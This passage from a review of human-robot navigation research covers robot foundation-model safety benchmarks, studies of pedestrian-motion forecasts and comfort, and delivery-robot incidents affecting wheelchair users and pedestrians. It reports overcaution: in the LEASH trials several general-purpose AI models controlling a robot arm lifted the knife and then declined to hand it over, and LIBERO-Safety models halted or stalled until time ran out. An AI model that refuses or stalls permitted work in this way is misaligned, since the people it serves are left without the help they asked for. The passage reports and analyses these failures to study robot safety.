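The researchers then retrained the model in two stages. The first used 26,663 pairs of scenes with a person or an object in the same place, and penalised the model unless it gave the person at least 15 cm more clearance than the object. For the second, the researchers looked ahead in the recordings. If the robot would come within 30 cm of an obstacle in the next second or so, the model learned to slow down and steer away. If it would come within 15 cm, the model learned to stop, which the robot had almost never done in the original demonstrations.

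| Model | Frames with less than 0.6 m of clearance, out of 4,902 | Correct in person–object comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,460 | 53% |
| After the first stage | 2,580 | 96% |
| After both stages | 334 | 93% |

The first stage taught the model to treat people differently from objects, but near-collisions rose slightly. Most of the safety gain came only after the second stage. The final model still gave people only 4.5 cm more room than objects on average, so its high score for telling them apart reflects a small difference in behaviour.

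These figures come from recorded frames, in which a pedestrian's next step is the same whatever path the model chooses. The second stage has the same limit, because its warnings describe only what happened around the robot in the recording, so they don't cover what would have happened if it had moved differently. The retrained model is safer, but on this evidence it still represents a pedestrian as a moving shape with a slightly wider margin than before.

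Low near-collision counts can also be misleading. NoMaD, an older navigation model in the same comparison, had only 511 near-collisions, but it completed 0.4% of the journey to the goal.

### Hands on fixed paths

Most VLAs control arms, not wheeled robots, so the people near them are often represented by a hand. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated benchmark in which an arm has to complete a task without touching a hand that is holding something. The hand stays still, or moves back and forth along a line or around a circle. Its motion doesn't depend on the robot's, and it never pulls away from an approaching gripper or reaches for the same bowl, so a model trained on these scenes can't learn from them that people react.

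Cui and colleagues trained eight VLAs on collision-free demonstrations and counted a run as successful only if the arm finished the task without breaking a safety rule. The unfamiliar hands in the last column were stationary, with poses and objects not in the training data.

| Model | Still hand | Moving hand | Unfamiliar hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61% | 51% | 43% |
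| VLA-JEPA | 45% | 53% | 47% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 51% | 55% | 50% |
| π0.5 | 55% | 59% | 51% |

With unfamiliar hands, π0.5 collided in 10% of runs and failed without a collision in nearly 40%. Across the benchmark, Cui and colleagues found that models often failed by halting too cautiously, moving back and forth until time ran out, or picking up the wrong object. The first two failures resemble the freezing robot problem, although no planner had judged every path unsafe.

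Ten times as many demonstrations cut π0.5's collision rate with unfamiliar hands only slightly, from 12.7% to 10%. A conventional motion planner that had the exact position of everything succeeded in 87% of runs and had no collisions. That comparison favours the planner, since a real robot never has perfect measurements, but it shows that a good obstacle model, which the VLAs had not reliably learned, would have been enough for most of these tasks.

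### Knowing that it would hurt

Much of developers' safety testing doesn't address whether robots learn that people are agents. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a benchmark for semantic safety, meaning the many common-sense rules that nobody could list in full, such as not pointing a knife at someone or not serving peanuts to a person with a nut allergy. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on its first robot models of that name, describes tests in which models answered questions about such situations and were scored on how often their answers matched human judgements.

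This knowledge is useful because a distance sensor can't detect hazards such as a nut allergy. But a correct answer about a knife doesn't show that the robot can keep the knife away from a moving hand. The question describes the danger, and the model usually has time to think. To avoid the hand, the robot has to find it in a stream of images, work out where its own arm is, and move in time.

ASIMOV-2.0 came closer to that by adding video and the physical limits of particular robots. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) reports that models performed differently on text than on images and video, and that smaller or faster models were usually less accurate. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, every leading model tested broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to combine a robot's limits, physics and visual input. Those models included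 GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested the perception step on newer models. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 were given short clips of a simulated robot sharing a home with a person. In one task, the models had to classify whether the robot was touching a person, touching something else or moving safely. In another, they had to predict whether a collision was about to happen. The best score on either task was 56%, on a measure that averages performance over the three possible answers. A human expert reached 74%.

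The models also raised many false alarms. Given ordinary colour images from the robot's and the person's viewpoints, GPT-5.5 warned of a collision in 77% of near misses, where the robot and the person came close but did not touch. A robot that stopped for every such warning would spend much of its time standing still in a busy kitchen.

Even a correct warning could come too late. The clips of an imminent collision with a person ended between 0.17 and 0.67 seconds before contact. The corridor robot described earlier needs 1.7 seconds to stop from 1.0 m/s, so it would still hit the person. The robot arm that takes 0.4 seconds to react and brake could stop in time in some of the clips if the model produced the warning almost instantly.

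Vo and Phung (2026), in *Beyond Behaviour*, looked for the link between perception and movement inside three VLAs. They showed the models frames from videos in which household robots cause harm, such as a fire or a stabbing, and instructed them to complete the household task. The models' internal signals changed sharply when the harm became visible, mainly in the parts that process images and language and less in the part that generates movements. In most settings, the first movement the models generated took the gripper towards the danger.

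This evidence is weaker than it looks. Only about a third of the increase in the image and language signals remained after accounting for how much the picture had changed. Vo and Phung did not compare the movements with those in calm scenes, so the arm might have reached for the same spot even if nothing had gone wrong. They accept that their results don't show that the models recognised danger, or that danger changed what the models did.

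In tests with real people nearby, robots have also failed by not carrying out the task. In *LEASH* (2026), four general-purpose models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) controlled a real robot arm that had to move a cleaver around a hand or pass a small knife to a person. None of them completed either task safely. Many runs ended before the required movement, and in some the robot lifted its arm and then declined, or moved the knife away and never handed it over. The two GPT models had rarely declined such tasks in simulation. A robot that cannot handle a cleaver safely should refuse, but refusing leaves the person without the help they asked for.

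### The layer beneath

Because learned models make such errors, developers put simpler safety systems beneath them. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers, in which the model reasons about whether an action is safe and lower-level systems handle physical dangers such as collisions. A lower layer might enforce a separation distance or a force limit, whatever movement the VLA outputs.

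Such checks run faster than a large network and, like the separation formula, are easier to verify. Benchmark runs give much weaker assurance about a VLA. Each column of the hand-avoidance table covers 150 runs per model. A model with no collisions in 150 independent runs could still have a true collision rate as high as 2%, and the result would apply only to scenes like those tested. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* presents the reliability that safety standards require as a goal models could meet once such gaps close.

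Google now also trains the model itself to stop for people. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, from July 2026, reports that the model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. Google has a Human Proximity benchmark for this ability. Google DeepMind (2026) also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a supervising model refuses unsafe requests from a VLA and asks for human help when uncertain. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that the models' stopping feature is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

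The Robot Report describes Gemini Robotics ER 2 as detecting people and then calling a safety tool. If the model misses someone, it won't call the tool, but a separate safety layer with its own sensors could still stop the robot. In both designs, stopping whenever a person is near is a form of speed and separation monitoring, even when a sophisticated network detects the person.

An independent layer can still do little about actions that are dangerous for reasons it doesn't measure. A robot can stay within its speed and force limits while serving peanuts to someone with an allergy or offering a knife blade first. *LEASH* adds safety gates to the software that directs the robot, but notes that long VLA skills are harder to supervise. If a gate approved a ten-second movement only at the start, a person walking at 1.4 m/s could start 14 m away and reach the arm by the time it finished.

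The safety layer also can't teach the policy how people react. Suppose a policy has learned from a crowd simulated with ORCA that people step aside, and the robot meets someone who is waiting for it to go first. If the layer enforces a minimum distance, it stops the robot, but the policy keeps commanding the same movement and neither the robot nor the person moves. If the layer allows gentle contact, the robot may keep pushing against the person with a force below the limit.

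The stop also puts the robot in a situation it may not have met in training, since the demonstrations contain few stops and a simulator may have had no safety layer. Hu and colleagues built a planner for automated cars that took future overrides into account when choosing a manoeuvre. Developers could prepare a learned policy for overrides by training it with the safety layer switched on, among simulated people who sometimes step aside, sometimes wait and sometimes haven't noticed the robot.

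## Are people better off around robots with better models of them?

Researchers usually judge a model of people by how closely its forecasts match where people went, but people who share a room with a robot have other concerns, such as whether it gets in their way and how close it comes. To find out whether better forecasts help with those concerns, several teams have tested robots with simpler and richer models among volunteers. The gains have mostly been small, and by some measures people did slightly worse with the richer models.

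### Scoring a forecast

The usual score is the average displacement error (ADE), which is the average distance between a person's predicted and actual positions:

ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖s_t − s_t*‖

Here s_t is the predicted position at step t, s_t* is the actual one, and T is the number of steps in the forecast.

The score treats errors in every direction alike. Suppose a person is walking at 1.2 m/s. In 3 seconds, she will reach the point where her path crosses the robot's. If the robot goes ahead, it will block that point from 2 to 4 seconds from now. One forecast puts her speed at 0.8 m/s and another at 1.6 m/s.

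| Time | Distance she walks | Slow forecast | Fast forecast | Error of each forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.2 m | 0.8 m | 1.6 m | 0.4 m |
| 2 s | 2.4 m | 1.6 m | 3.2 m | 0.8 m |
| 3 s | 3.6 m | 2.4 m | 4.8 m | 1.2 m |

Both forecasts have an ADE of 0.8 m. The slow forecast has her arriving after 4.5 seconds, by which time the robot will have gone, so the planner sends the robot across and she walks into its path. The fast forecast has her arriving after 2.25 seconds, so the planner makes the robot wait. The first error risks a collision, and the second delays the robot by a few seconds.

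### Eighty people and six tables

In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton and colleagues compared forecast error with people's experience in their block-building trials. They analysed results from 80 people, half at the University of Michigan and half at LAAS, a laboratory in Toulouse, and excluded another 16 because of technical faults during their sessions.

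The volunteers worked in pairs at six small tables around the edge of a room 3.5 m square. Each person built towers from two colours of blocks, which lay in piles on opposite sides, so both had to keep crossing the room. The robot drove from table to table, changing sides each time. The researchers told the volunteers that it was monitoring their progress, and asked them to walk at a natural pace and not to talk, which stopped the pairs from agreeing on how to pass each other. Each pair did five trials of about three and a half minutes, one for each model of people, in an order that varied between pairs.

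The Michigan study used a Stretch, which weighs 24.5 kg and has a base about 33 cm square. The Toulouse study used a PR2, which is twice as wide and weighs 227 kg. Both robots are roughly as tall as a ten-year-old child, and neither drove faster than 0.3 m/s, a quarter of walking speed. By the spring formula used for contact limits, 0.3 m/s is also about the fastest a 227 kg mass could bump into a free-standing adult's chest without exceeding the force limit.

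The researchers measured productivity as goals reached per second, and averaged the person's rate and the robot's for a team score. They also measured how far people turned away from the direct line to their goal and how sharply they changed speed. After each trial, the volunteers rated their discomfort and workload, including frustration and mental effort.

### Accuracy with little reward

The five models ranged from one with no perception of people to CoHAN, which assumes that people cooperate. Four of them produced a forecast that the researchers could score.

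| Model | ADE in Michigan | ADE in Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| Constant velocity | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| Human Scene Transformer | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| CoHAN | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

Constant-velocity prediction had the lowest error at both sites. In Michigan, CoHAN did worse than assuming that everyone stands still. But none of the forecasts was good. Even constant-velocity prediction was off by an average of a third of the room's width in Michigan, probably because people fetching blocks stop and turn every few seconds. The Human Scene Transformer was trained on pedestrians on a street, who stop and turn much less often.

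Stratton and colleagues found that lower error went with fewer goals per second, both for the people and for the team (p < 0.001). They had expected it to make people more productive and more comfortable. People changed speed more gently when the error was lower, but their ratings of discomfort and workload were not significantly related to it. With lower error, people's routes were more direct in Michigan and less direct in Toulouse.

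This does not show that accuracy slows people down, because much of the variation in error came from differences between four models, which also differed in other ways. CoHAN, for example, updated the robot's plan much less often than the simpler models did. The static model also made the robot behave timidly, which may have left people more room to work.

To explain why ADE was such a poor guide, the researchers grouped forecasts whose ADEs were within 5 cm of each other. Forecasts in the same group still varied widely in how accurately they predicted people's speed and how directly people walked. These differences have to shrink as ADE approaches zero, but current models are far from zero in a room like this one.

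An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) used a Honda robot that balances on a ball and moves at about 0.8 m/s. It crossed a lab space of 3.6 by 4.5 m among people who walked normally, ignored it, or set off one way and suddenly turned back. With three people walking normally, a neural network's predictions of their positions were off by 0.26 m on average, compared with 0.39 m for predictions that assumed constant velocity. The robot's safety and travel time were indistinguishable between the two methods.

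Those figures may overstate the network's advantage, because its score seems to come from the best of 20 guesses. When it made only one guess, it did worse than constant-velocity prediction with people who ignored the robot or turned back. The planner also chose among only ten directions, 36 degrees apart, so a forecast that was better by a few centimetres would often have led to the same choice.

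In at least one study, better prediction did help. *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation* (2025) describes tests on a Continental delivery robot called Corriere, which moved more safely and smoothly in crowded scenes with a learned predictor than with constant-velocity prediction. The learned predictor's forecasts were also broader and more cautious in real use, so some of the benefit may have come from caution, which engineers could also get by widening the safety band around a simple forecast.

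### People who did not make room

CoHAN assumes that people will cooperate in avoiding collisions, so Stratton and colleagues checked whether they did. Their measure, responsibility, is positive when a person's movement helps avoid a coming collision, negative when it makes the collision more direct, and zero when it does neither.

| Site | Robot towards people | People towards robot |
|---|---|---|
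| Michigan | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Toulouse | 0.18 | 0.02 |

At both sites the robot did significantly more of the avoiding (p < 0.001). In Michigan, people on average moved slightly further into its path. They often ignored the small Stretch and reached around it to place a block. In Toulouse, where the robot was nine times as heavy, people gave way more often, and CoHAN's forecasts were much more accurate. The robot's size may explain the difference, but the sites also differed in country and in the volunteers' ages.

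A person can get a negative score without being stubborn. If the robot is standing in front of the table where her next block goes, she has to move towards it to do her job. The robot in Michigan sometimes got stuck beside a table and blocked the same person repeatedly.

People also took less direct routes around CoHAN than around any other version of the robot (p < 0.001). They reported more discomfort with it than with the static or constant-velocity models (p < 0.05), and found it more frustrating than the static version. The Human Scene Transformer did better, leading to gentler changes of speed than the static and constant-velocity models. One volunteer thought a person was driving the robot by remote control. But the transformer's discomfort ratings were still no better than those for the two simpler models.

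These results seem to conflict with the Caltech cafeteria tests, where a planner that assumed cooperation had far fewer unsafe runs than one that did not. One reason may be that diners crossing a hall can easily step aside, while a person at a worktable can't. The planners also worked differently. The cafeteria planner was coupled, but the shared controller in the block-building trials took a forecast from each model and held it fixed while comparing possible trajectories for the robot. The trials therefore tested agent models within largely decoupled planning, and a fully coupled planner might have done better.

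### Who gives up time?

The robot that did not perceive people took the most direct routes and reached its goals fastest. Teams scored higher with it than with CoHAN or the Human Scene Transformer (p < 0.001). People also changed speed least around it, and one comment described it as more predictable.

The team score overrates a pushy robot, though, because it counts a robot's arrival at a table as much as a person's progress with a tower. If the robot gains more from pushing past people than they lose, the score goes up. The volunteers were less happy with the arrangement than the score suggests, reporting more discomfort than with the Human Scene Transformer (p < 0.01).

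Across all the trials, people walked faster when the robot took longer routes. In Toulouse, people took less direct paths when the robot moved faster, and they reported more discomfort when it was both faster and more direct. In a room this small, the robot and the people compete for floor space, so a better forecast helps the people only if the planner uses it to give them more of that space. The controller could have used a perfect forecast to send the robot through every gap before the people. The weights in its objective determine how much it favours people, and these were the same for all five models.

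### A robot that never swerves

The block-building trials had no condition without a moving robot, so they can't show how much any of the robots hindered people. *A Study in Zucker* (Day and Karamouzas, 2024) included one. Six graduate students walked across a 6 m by 6 m lobby, alone or in groups of up to three, with and without a TurtleBot 2, a robot 42 cm tall that moved at no more than 0.5 m/s.

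One controller drove the robot in a straight line at constant speed and never reacted to anyone. Two others anticipated collisions and steered to avoid them. One calculated the time left before a collision, and the other was a version of CADRL, the policy trained in simulated crowds. Day and Karamouzas expected both to be easier on people than the straight-line controller.

People's speed, travel time, directness and safety did not differ significantly between the three controllers. Safety here means the share of recorded moments in which a person was more than 1.5 seconds from colliding with anyone, assuming everyone kept their present velocity. There were several near-collisions but no collisions. When people and the robot crossed at right angles, only the two anticipating controllers left people about as efficient as they were without a robot. In a busier crossing, only the controller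 that drove the robot straight did.

Day and Karamouzas suggest that people quickly saw that the robot would not react and made small adjustments early. When the robot adjusted as well, people had to guess what it would do next. This is the problem behind the reciprocal dance, and legible motion is meant to solve it. A crude robot can therefore be easy to share a room with if it is slow and its path is obvious.

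However, with only six people, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The students could also see their goals and the whole lobby, and a robot that drives straight would be much harder to deal with if it came round a corner.

Their recordings also show that people treat a small robot differently from another person. When two people are less than about 0.3 seconds from a collision, they almost never keep heading towards each other. People sometimes did keep heading towards the TurtleBot when they were that close to a collision, perhaps because they could sidestep it or step over it at the last moment. Day and Karamouzas do not expect people to do this around humanoids or fast transport robots, but it matches how the Michigan volunteers behaved around the Stretch. A robot that learned about people from recordings of pedestrians would not be prepared for this behaviour.

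### Time to collision and comfort

One of the clearer improvements in comfort came from a robot that still treated people as moving shapes. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, steered a 25 kg wheeled robot with two versions of the social force model. In the older version, the imaginary force that pushes the robot away from a person depends only on distance. In the newer one, it depends on the projected time to collision:

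t_c = ‖d‖² / (d · v)

Here d is the vector between the robot and the person, and v is their relative velocity. The formula divides the distance by the speed at which the gap is closing.

Suppose someone walking at 1.4 m/s is 2.8 m from the robot. With the settings in the paper, the distance rule pushes the robot away with a force of 29 newtons at any speed. The time rule gives 49 newtons if the robot approaches at 0.7 m/s and 289 newtons if it approaches at 2.1 m/s, so a fast robot reacts much earlier.

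Thirty-two adults walked towards the robot in a hallway 3.2 m wide. The robot's speed limit was 2.5 m/s, several times that of the robots in the other trials.

| Average over trials | Distance rule | Time rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 0.58 s | 1.01 s |
| Closest distance | 0.73 m | 0.99 m |
| Comfort rating out of 5 (median) | 3 | 4 |

These are large differences, but the robot was significantly slower with the time rule. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that they could perhaps have tuned the distance rule so that it gave similar comfort and slowed the robot by a similar amount.

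They also prove that both versions are stable, so the robot's speed and the other quantities in the encounter stay within limits as long as people's reactions do. This rules out a back-and-forth that escalates without limit, but a collision can still happen within those limits.

In other trials, a trained operator steered the robot by remote control at a constant 1.4 or 2.8 m/s, while the volunteers believed it was driving itself. People found the operator's robot at 1.4 m/s slightly more comfortable than the robot with the time rule (p = 0.05), even though it was faster and left them less time. They also rated it much smoother. A human operator presumably understands pedestrians better than any current software, so this may suggest that a much better model would help. But the constant speed alone could have made the robot feel smooth.

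*Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) appears to analyse the same remote-controlled trials in more detail. Of six measures of the robot's motion, the shortest time to collision had the strongest link with comfort, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The link with the closest distance was almost as strong, at 0.22. Jafari and colleagues combined all six measures to predict whether a person would feel comfortable. Their predictor was right in 66% of trials, but people were comfortable in 66% of trials, so always predicting "comfortable" would have done about as well. They also tested the predictor on the data they had used to build it, which usually makes a predictor look more accurate than it is.

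*Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot Using a Predictive Social Force Model* (Jafari, Tsai and Liu, 2026) then added constant-velocity prediction to both rules. The software averaged the predicted force over the next two seconds. Ten young men each met the robot 20 times in a hallway of the same width, with a speed limit of 2.0 m/s. The time rule again improved the safety measures, while prediction added little to them and made no significant difference to comfort. This is unsurprising for the time rule, because dividing distance by closing speed is already a simple constant-velocity forecast. The researchers did not retune the rules after adding prediction, and with ten people the study could have detected only a fairly large effect.

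With the time rule, the robot nearly stopped just before it reached the person. Some volunteers took this for hesitation and felt less comfortable. A planner that brakes to increase the time to collision can still make people uneasy.

### Eleven hours with a slow robot

None of these trials was large enough to measure injuries. The 80-person study included about 11 hours of robot time, or 2.3 hours for each model. If robots using one model injured someone every thousand hours, a warehouse running fifty of them around the clock would average more than one injury a day, but 2.3 hours of testing would almost certainly include no injuries. Discomfort and near approaches are useful measures because they happen often enough to count, but it is largely unknown whether they rise and fall with injuries.

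The conditions also made it easy for people to compensate for a bad model. A robot moving at 0.3 m/s takes more than 3 seconds to reach someone a metre away, usually long enough for that person to notice it and step aside. At 2.0 m/s it takes half a second, but the faster robots met one person at a time, head-on, in a hallway where that person expected them. All the volunteers were adults who knew they were in a robot experiment. The robot that ignored people did well because people did all the avoiding, and it could not protect someone who had her back to it.

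An engineer choosing a model for a slow robot among alert adults therefore has good reason to start with constant-velocity prediction. A more complicated model should replace it only after doing better in trials with people, since a lower ADE on recorded walks is weak evidence that it will. Even the simplest forecast needs sensors that detect people, and these results don't suggest that a robot can do without them.

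Workplaces add two complications. *But where are you going*, a paper on mobile robots in industry, notes that people in lab studies often have more freedom than workers do to choose whether to interact with a robot. A warehouse worker may have to pass an awkward robot all day, rather than put up with it for a few minutes as a volunteer does. The paper also notes that engineers may have to restrict how a robot moves to avoid accidental emergency stops. These restrictions may prevent a robot from ever using an excellent model of people at close range, where workers would notice the difference.

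## Who is shut out when robots cannot share space with people?

A warehouse can prevent awkward encounters between workers and robots by giving the robots their own floor. Someone decides to close that floor to people, and everyone knows where the boundary is. On a pavement, people can lose space without anyone deciding to exclude them, because pedestrians keep stepping aside for robots. Other people lose access because their bodies look or move in ways the robot's designers did not allow for.

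### Floors that only robots use

In many Amazon warehouses, low wheeled robots carry shelves of goods across a fenced floor to workers at stations along its edge. A technician who has to go in, perhaps to pick up a dropped box, wears a vest that signals the robots to slow down or stop. The rest of the time, the robots can drive fast and close together because nobody is on the floor.

Robots can reduce some injuries and increase others. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots, and found about 40% fewer severe injuries but about 77% more less severe injuries in those with robots. The comparison covers the whole change to robotic work, so it cannot isolate the effect of the fence. The increase in less severe injuries may come from the work at the stations, where workers repeat the same few reaches all day at a pace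 that depends partly on how fast the shelves arrive.

The robots also take over the walking, so an employer may need fewer people to pick the same number of orders. But someone who cannot walk for eight hours might be able to work at a station, if the employer puts the shelves and screen within her reach.

Fencing robots off from people is generally easy to justify in a warehouse, because few people need to cross the floor and the employer can train those who do. Better sensing may also let workers back into some of the fenced area. Amazon's Proteus, introduced in 2022, is designed to move among workers without a fence. A city has much less reason to reserve a pavement for robots, since the people on it may have no other safe route.

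### Walkers who give way

In *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?* (2016), Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues tested who goes first when a person and a robot are about to cross paths. Seven volunteers walked through a gap between two walls in a gymnasium, and a robot crossed in front of the gap at right angles to them. The robot was 1.42 m tall, weighed 25 kg and drove in a straight line at 1.4 m/s without ever reacting to anyone. The researchers measured each person's speed on the way to the gap and timed the robot's start so that the two would arrive at nearly the same moment.

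For every instant of the walk, the researchers calculated whether the walker or the robot would pass first, and how close they would come, if both kept their speed and direction. When the robot reached full speed, the walkers were on course to pass first in 174 of the 243 trials. In 70 of those, they changed their movement and let the robot go first. No walker who was on course to pass second went first.

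Giving way to the robot took people more effort than staying in front would have. In the trials where they gave way, they were typically on course to pass 0.29 m in front of the robot, measured between centres, which is close enough to collide. People who stayed in front after starting with less than about 1 m typically started with 0.8 m. Those who gave way would have needed to gain about half a metre to reach that distance, but they changed the predicted distance by 0.9 m to pass behind the robot.

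Vassallo and colleagues suggest that people did not know how the robot worked, had little experience of robots and could see that a collision would hurt. Caution made sense, because this robot would not have slowed down for anyone. Six of the seven volunteers were men, most of them young, and the researchers had told them that a moving obstacle might interfere with them. The experiment had no human crossers, so the comparison with how people treat each other relies on earlier studies.

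People do not defer to every robot. The volunteers in Michigan reached around a slow Stretch robot to place their blocks, and the students in the lobby sometimes kept walking towards a knee-high TurtleBot. People would probably defer more to a fast robot that looks heavy than to either of these.

### Two robots or two dozen

A resident quoted in CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots* said of meeting a delivery robot with its headlights on, "we instinctively got out of its way". *Make Room for Robots* (Moe and Andrews, 2026) uses the same encounter to introduce the problem of sharing city space with robots. MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'* reports that another Chicago family had to dodge a delivery robot on a walk, and that the father wondered what the street would be like with dozens of them.

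A pedestrian walking 500 m along a street at 1.4 m/s takes about six minutes. If delivery robots come towards her at the same speed and there is always one on that stretch, she meets about two. If there are always a dozen, she meets about 24, or one every 15 seconds. Stepping aside twice is a minor courtesy, but if she has to do it 24 times, the robots have priority, whatever the law is.

The robot's software may not register any of this as a problem. Each time someone moves over, the next measurement shows a clear pavement and the robot drives on. If an engineer later trains a policy on those recordings, the policy will learn that people get out of the way.

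Fleets can also take up space in ways that no single robot's planner accounts for. ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that a cluster of Coco robots blocked a Chicago pavement on a Monday in late summer 2026. Coco apologised and said an error had made several robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station. Each robot's path may have been reasonable on its own.

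### The woman who stood still

Some people refuse to move out of a robot's way. Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, regularly stood in front of delivery robots in Philadelphia, and police arrested her for it on 14 October 2026, according to Sottile (2026) in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*. Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia* reports that she usually delays a robot by 10 to 15 minutes to protest against lost jobs, cameras and machines on the pavement.

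Under Pennsylvania's Act 106 of 2020, delivery robots count as pedestrians but must give way to people on foot and cyclists. Marvin told reporters she had assumed she had more rights than the robot. Police cited her for disorderly conduct after she allegedly refused repeated instructions to move, so her case does not show that pedestrians have to yield to robots. Unlike most people who stand on a pavement, she was also blocking the robot on purpose.

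A protester, someone waiting for a bus and someone too unsteady to step off the kerb can all appear as the same stationary shape in a robot's planner. If the operator responds to long delays by calling the police, its staff need to work out which of these people is in front of the robot.

### Blocked at the kerb

People who can step aside for a robot lose a second or two, but someone in a wheelchair may be able to leave the pavement only at a kerb ramp, the short slope that leads down to a crossing.

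Emily Ackerman, then a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, wrote in CityLab (2019) that a Starship robot blocked her way off a four-lane street. She was crossing in her power wheelchair when she saw the robot standing motionless on the ramp at the far side. It stayed there while pedestrians crossed and did not move when she reached it. The lights changed while she was still in the road. She got onto the pavement by climbing the kerb beside the ramp, which jolts her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway up.

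The university paused the trial within two hours of her complaint, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). Starship first apologised and said that its robots were not supposed to wait on ramps. Moss reports in *Food robot testing has resumed* that the company issued a second statement later that day, without an apology. A spokesperson said that the robot's video showed Ackerman travelling past it without stopping.

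Both sides agree that she reached the pavement, but they disagree about whether the robot held her up. A video of her getting past would not by itself show that the ramp was clear. Starship seems to have taken the problem seriously. It changed the robots' map to leave more room at that junction, said it would review other junctions on campus, and brought back human supervision when testing resumed. The Spoon mentions a second wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, who said that a Starship robot had blocked her on a pavement in Pittsburgh earlier the same month.

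The robot could have detected Ackerman, predicted her path correctly and calculated that standing still was the safest response, and still have blocked the ramp she needed. A simple rule against stopping on ramps would have prevented this without any model of her goals. But the rule only works where the map shows the ramps, so a correction at one junction does little for the next.

A robot that stops also leaves the other person to find a way round it. Haben Girma, a deafblind lawyer, stopped to find out how a delivery robot would react to her and her guide dog. She hoped it would recognise a pedestrian and roll away, but it halted about a foot from the dog's nose and stayed there (Girma, 2020). She could not have used the lights and recorded messages that show most people what a robot is about to do.

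### A system built to predict intentions

In September 2025, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, ran into a Serve robot while riding his mobility scooter in West Hollywood. He told Disability Scoop (*A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy*, 2025) that the robot blocked him every way he turned, crossed the pavement to cut him off, and then braked suddenly as he accelerated to get round it. He said his scooter had not worked properly since.

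Serve said that its system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and yielding to them "instead caused the robot to impede their way". Because it sensed someone close by, the robot then came to a full stop, which Serve describes as its fail-safe state.

This looks a lot like the reciprocal dance. Serve did not publish the robot's forecasts, so it is unclear whether the system expected Chaney to move like someone on foot or predicted his movements well and chose a bad response. Either way, software meant to account for his intentions made the encounter worse than it would have been with a robot that kept to one side of the pavement.

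The stop then caused the collision. A scooter travelling at 2 m/s covers 1.4 m before braking if its rider takes 0.7 seconds to react. A person on foot can often turn sideways or put out a hand in that distance, but a scooter can't move sideways.

Serve said it regretted the incident and would improve its robots' navigation. Chaney asked the company to set up an accessibility council. His video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks, and he received death threats and accusations that he had staged the crash. People who expect that kind of response may not report future crashes.

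Older people have had similar trouble. A councillor in Glendale, California, told MyJoyOnline in 2026 that he had seen a stand-off between a delivery robot and an elderly person on one of the city's narrow pavements.

It is hard to say how common these encounters are. Policy Options cites a five-day study at Northern Arizona University in 2021, in which observers recorded 40 dangerous near misses between robots and pedestrians and 60 moderate-risk interactions. The robots were mostly to blame. That is 20 incidents a day on one campus, but the robots have changed since then, and we can't calculate a rate without the total number of encounters.

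### A wheelchair that moves backwards

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, has often described testing machine-learning models meant to guide automated vehicles through intersections. She tested them with a friend who pushes her own wheelchair backwards with her feet. By her account, every model would have driven on and hit her friend. The developers thought the training data included too few wheelchair users, so they trained the models on more. When Treviranus tested them again, they produced the same result with greater confidence.

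More data can easily have that effect. Suppose one wheelchair user in a thousand travels backwards. A model that had learned this rate exactly would assign a 99.9% probability to a wheelchair user moving in the direction she faces. That prediction would be wrong every time Treviranus's friend crossed a road.

Constant-velocity prediction, though cruder, would have done better than the forecast that was used. It ignores which way a wheelchair faces, so once she had moved about a metre, it would have predicted that she would enter the road. Uber's software made a mistake similar to the original forecast's in Tempe, when the category it had assigned overrode the measured movement.

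Treviranus's story is one person's account of models she does not name, so it is weak evidence about any current vehicle. But the mechanism is general, because training usually rewards a model for being right on average, and someone who moves unusually has almost no effect on that average.

### People the camera misses

A detector can also miss some groups of people more often than others. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern found in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) that standard image detectors were about five percentage points less accurate for pedestrians with darker skin. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues later tested eight research detectors on street scenes and reported that the miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. An early version of their study, from 2023, also reported a gap of about 7.5 points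 between people with lighter and darker skin.

These figures are out of date. They describe detectors built by research groups, not the ones in robots and cars on the street, and newer networks may be better or have different gaps. Current figures would require testing the detectors that companies use today, with separate results for children, skin tones and mobility aids.

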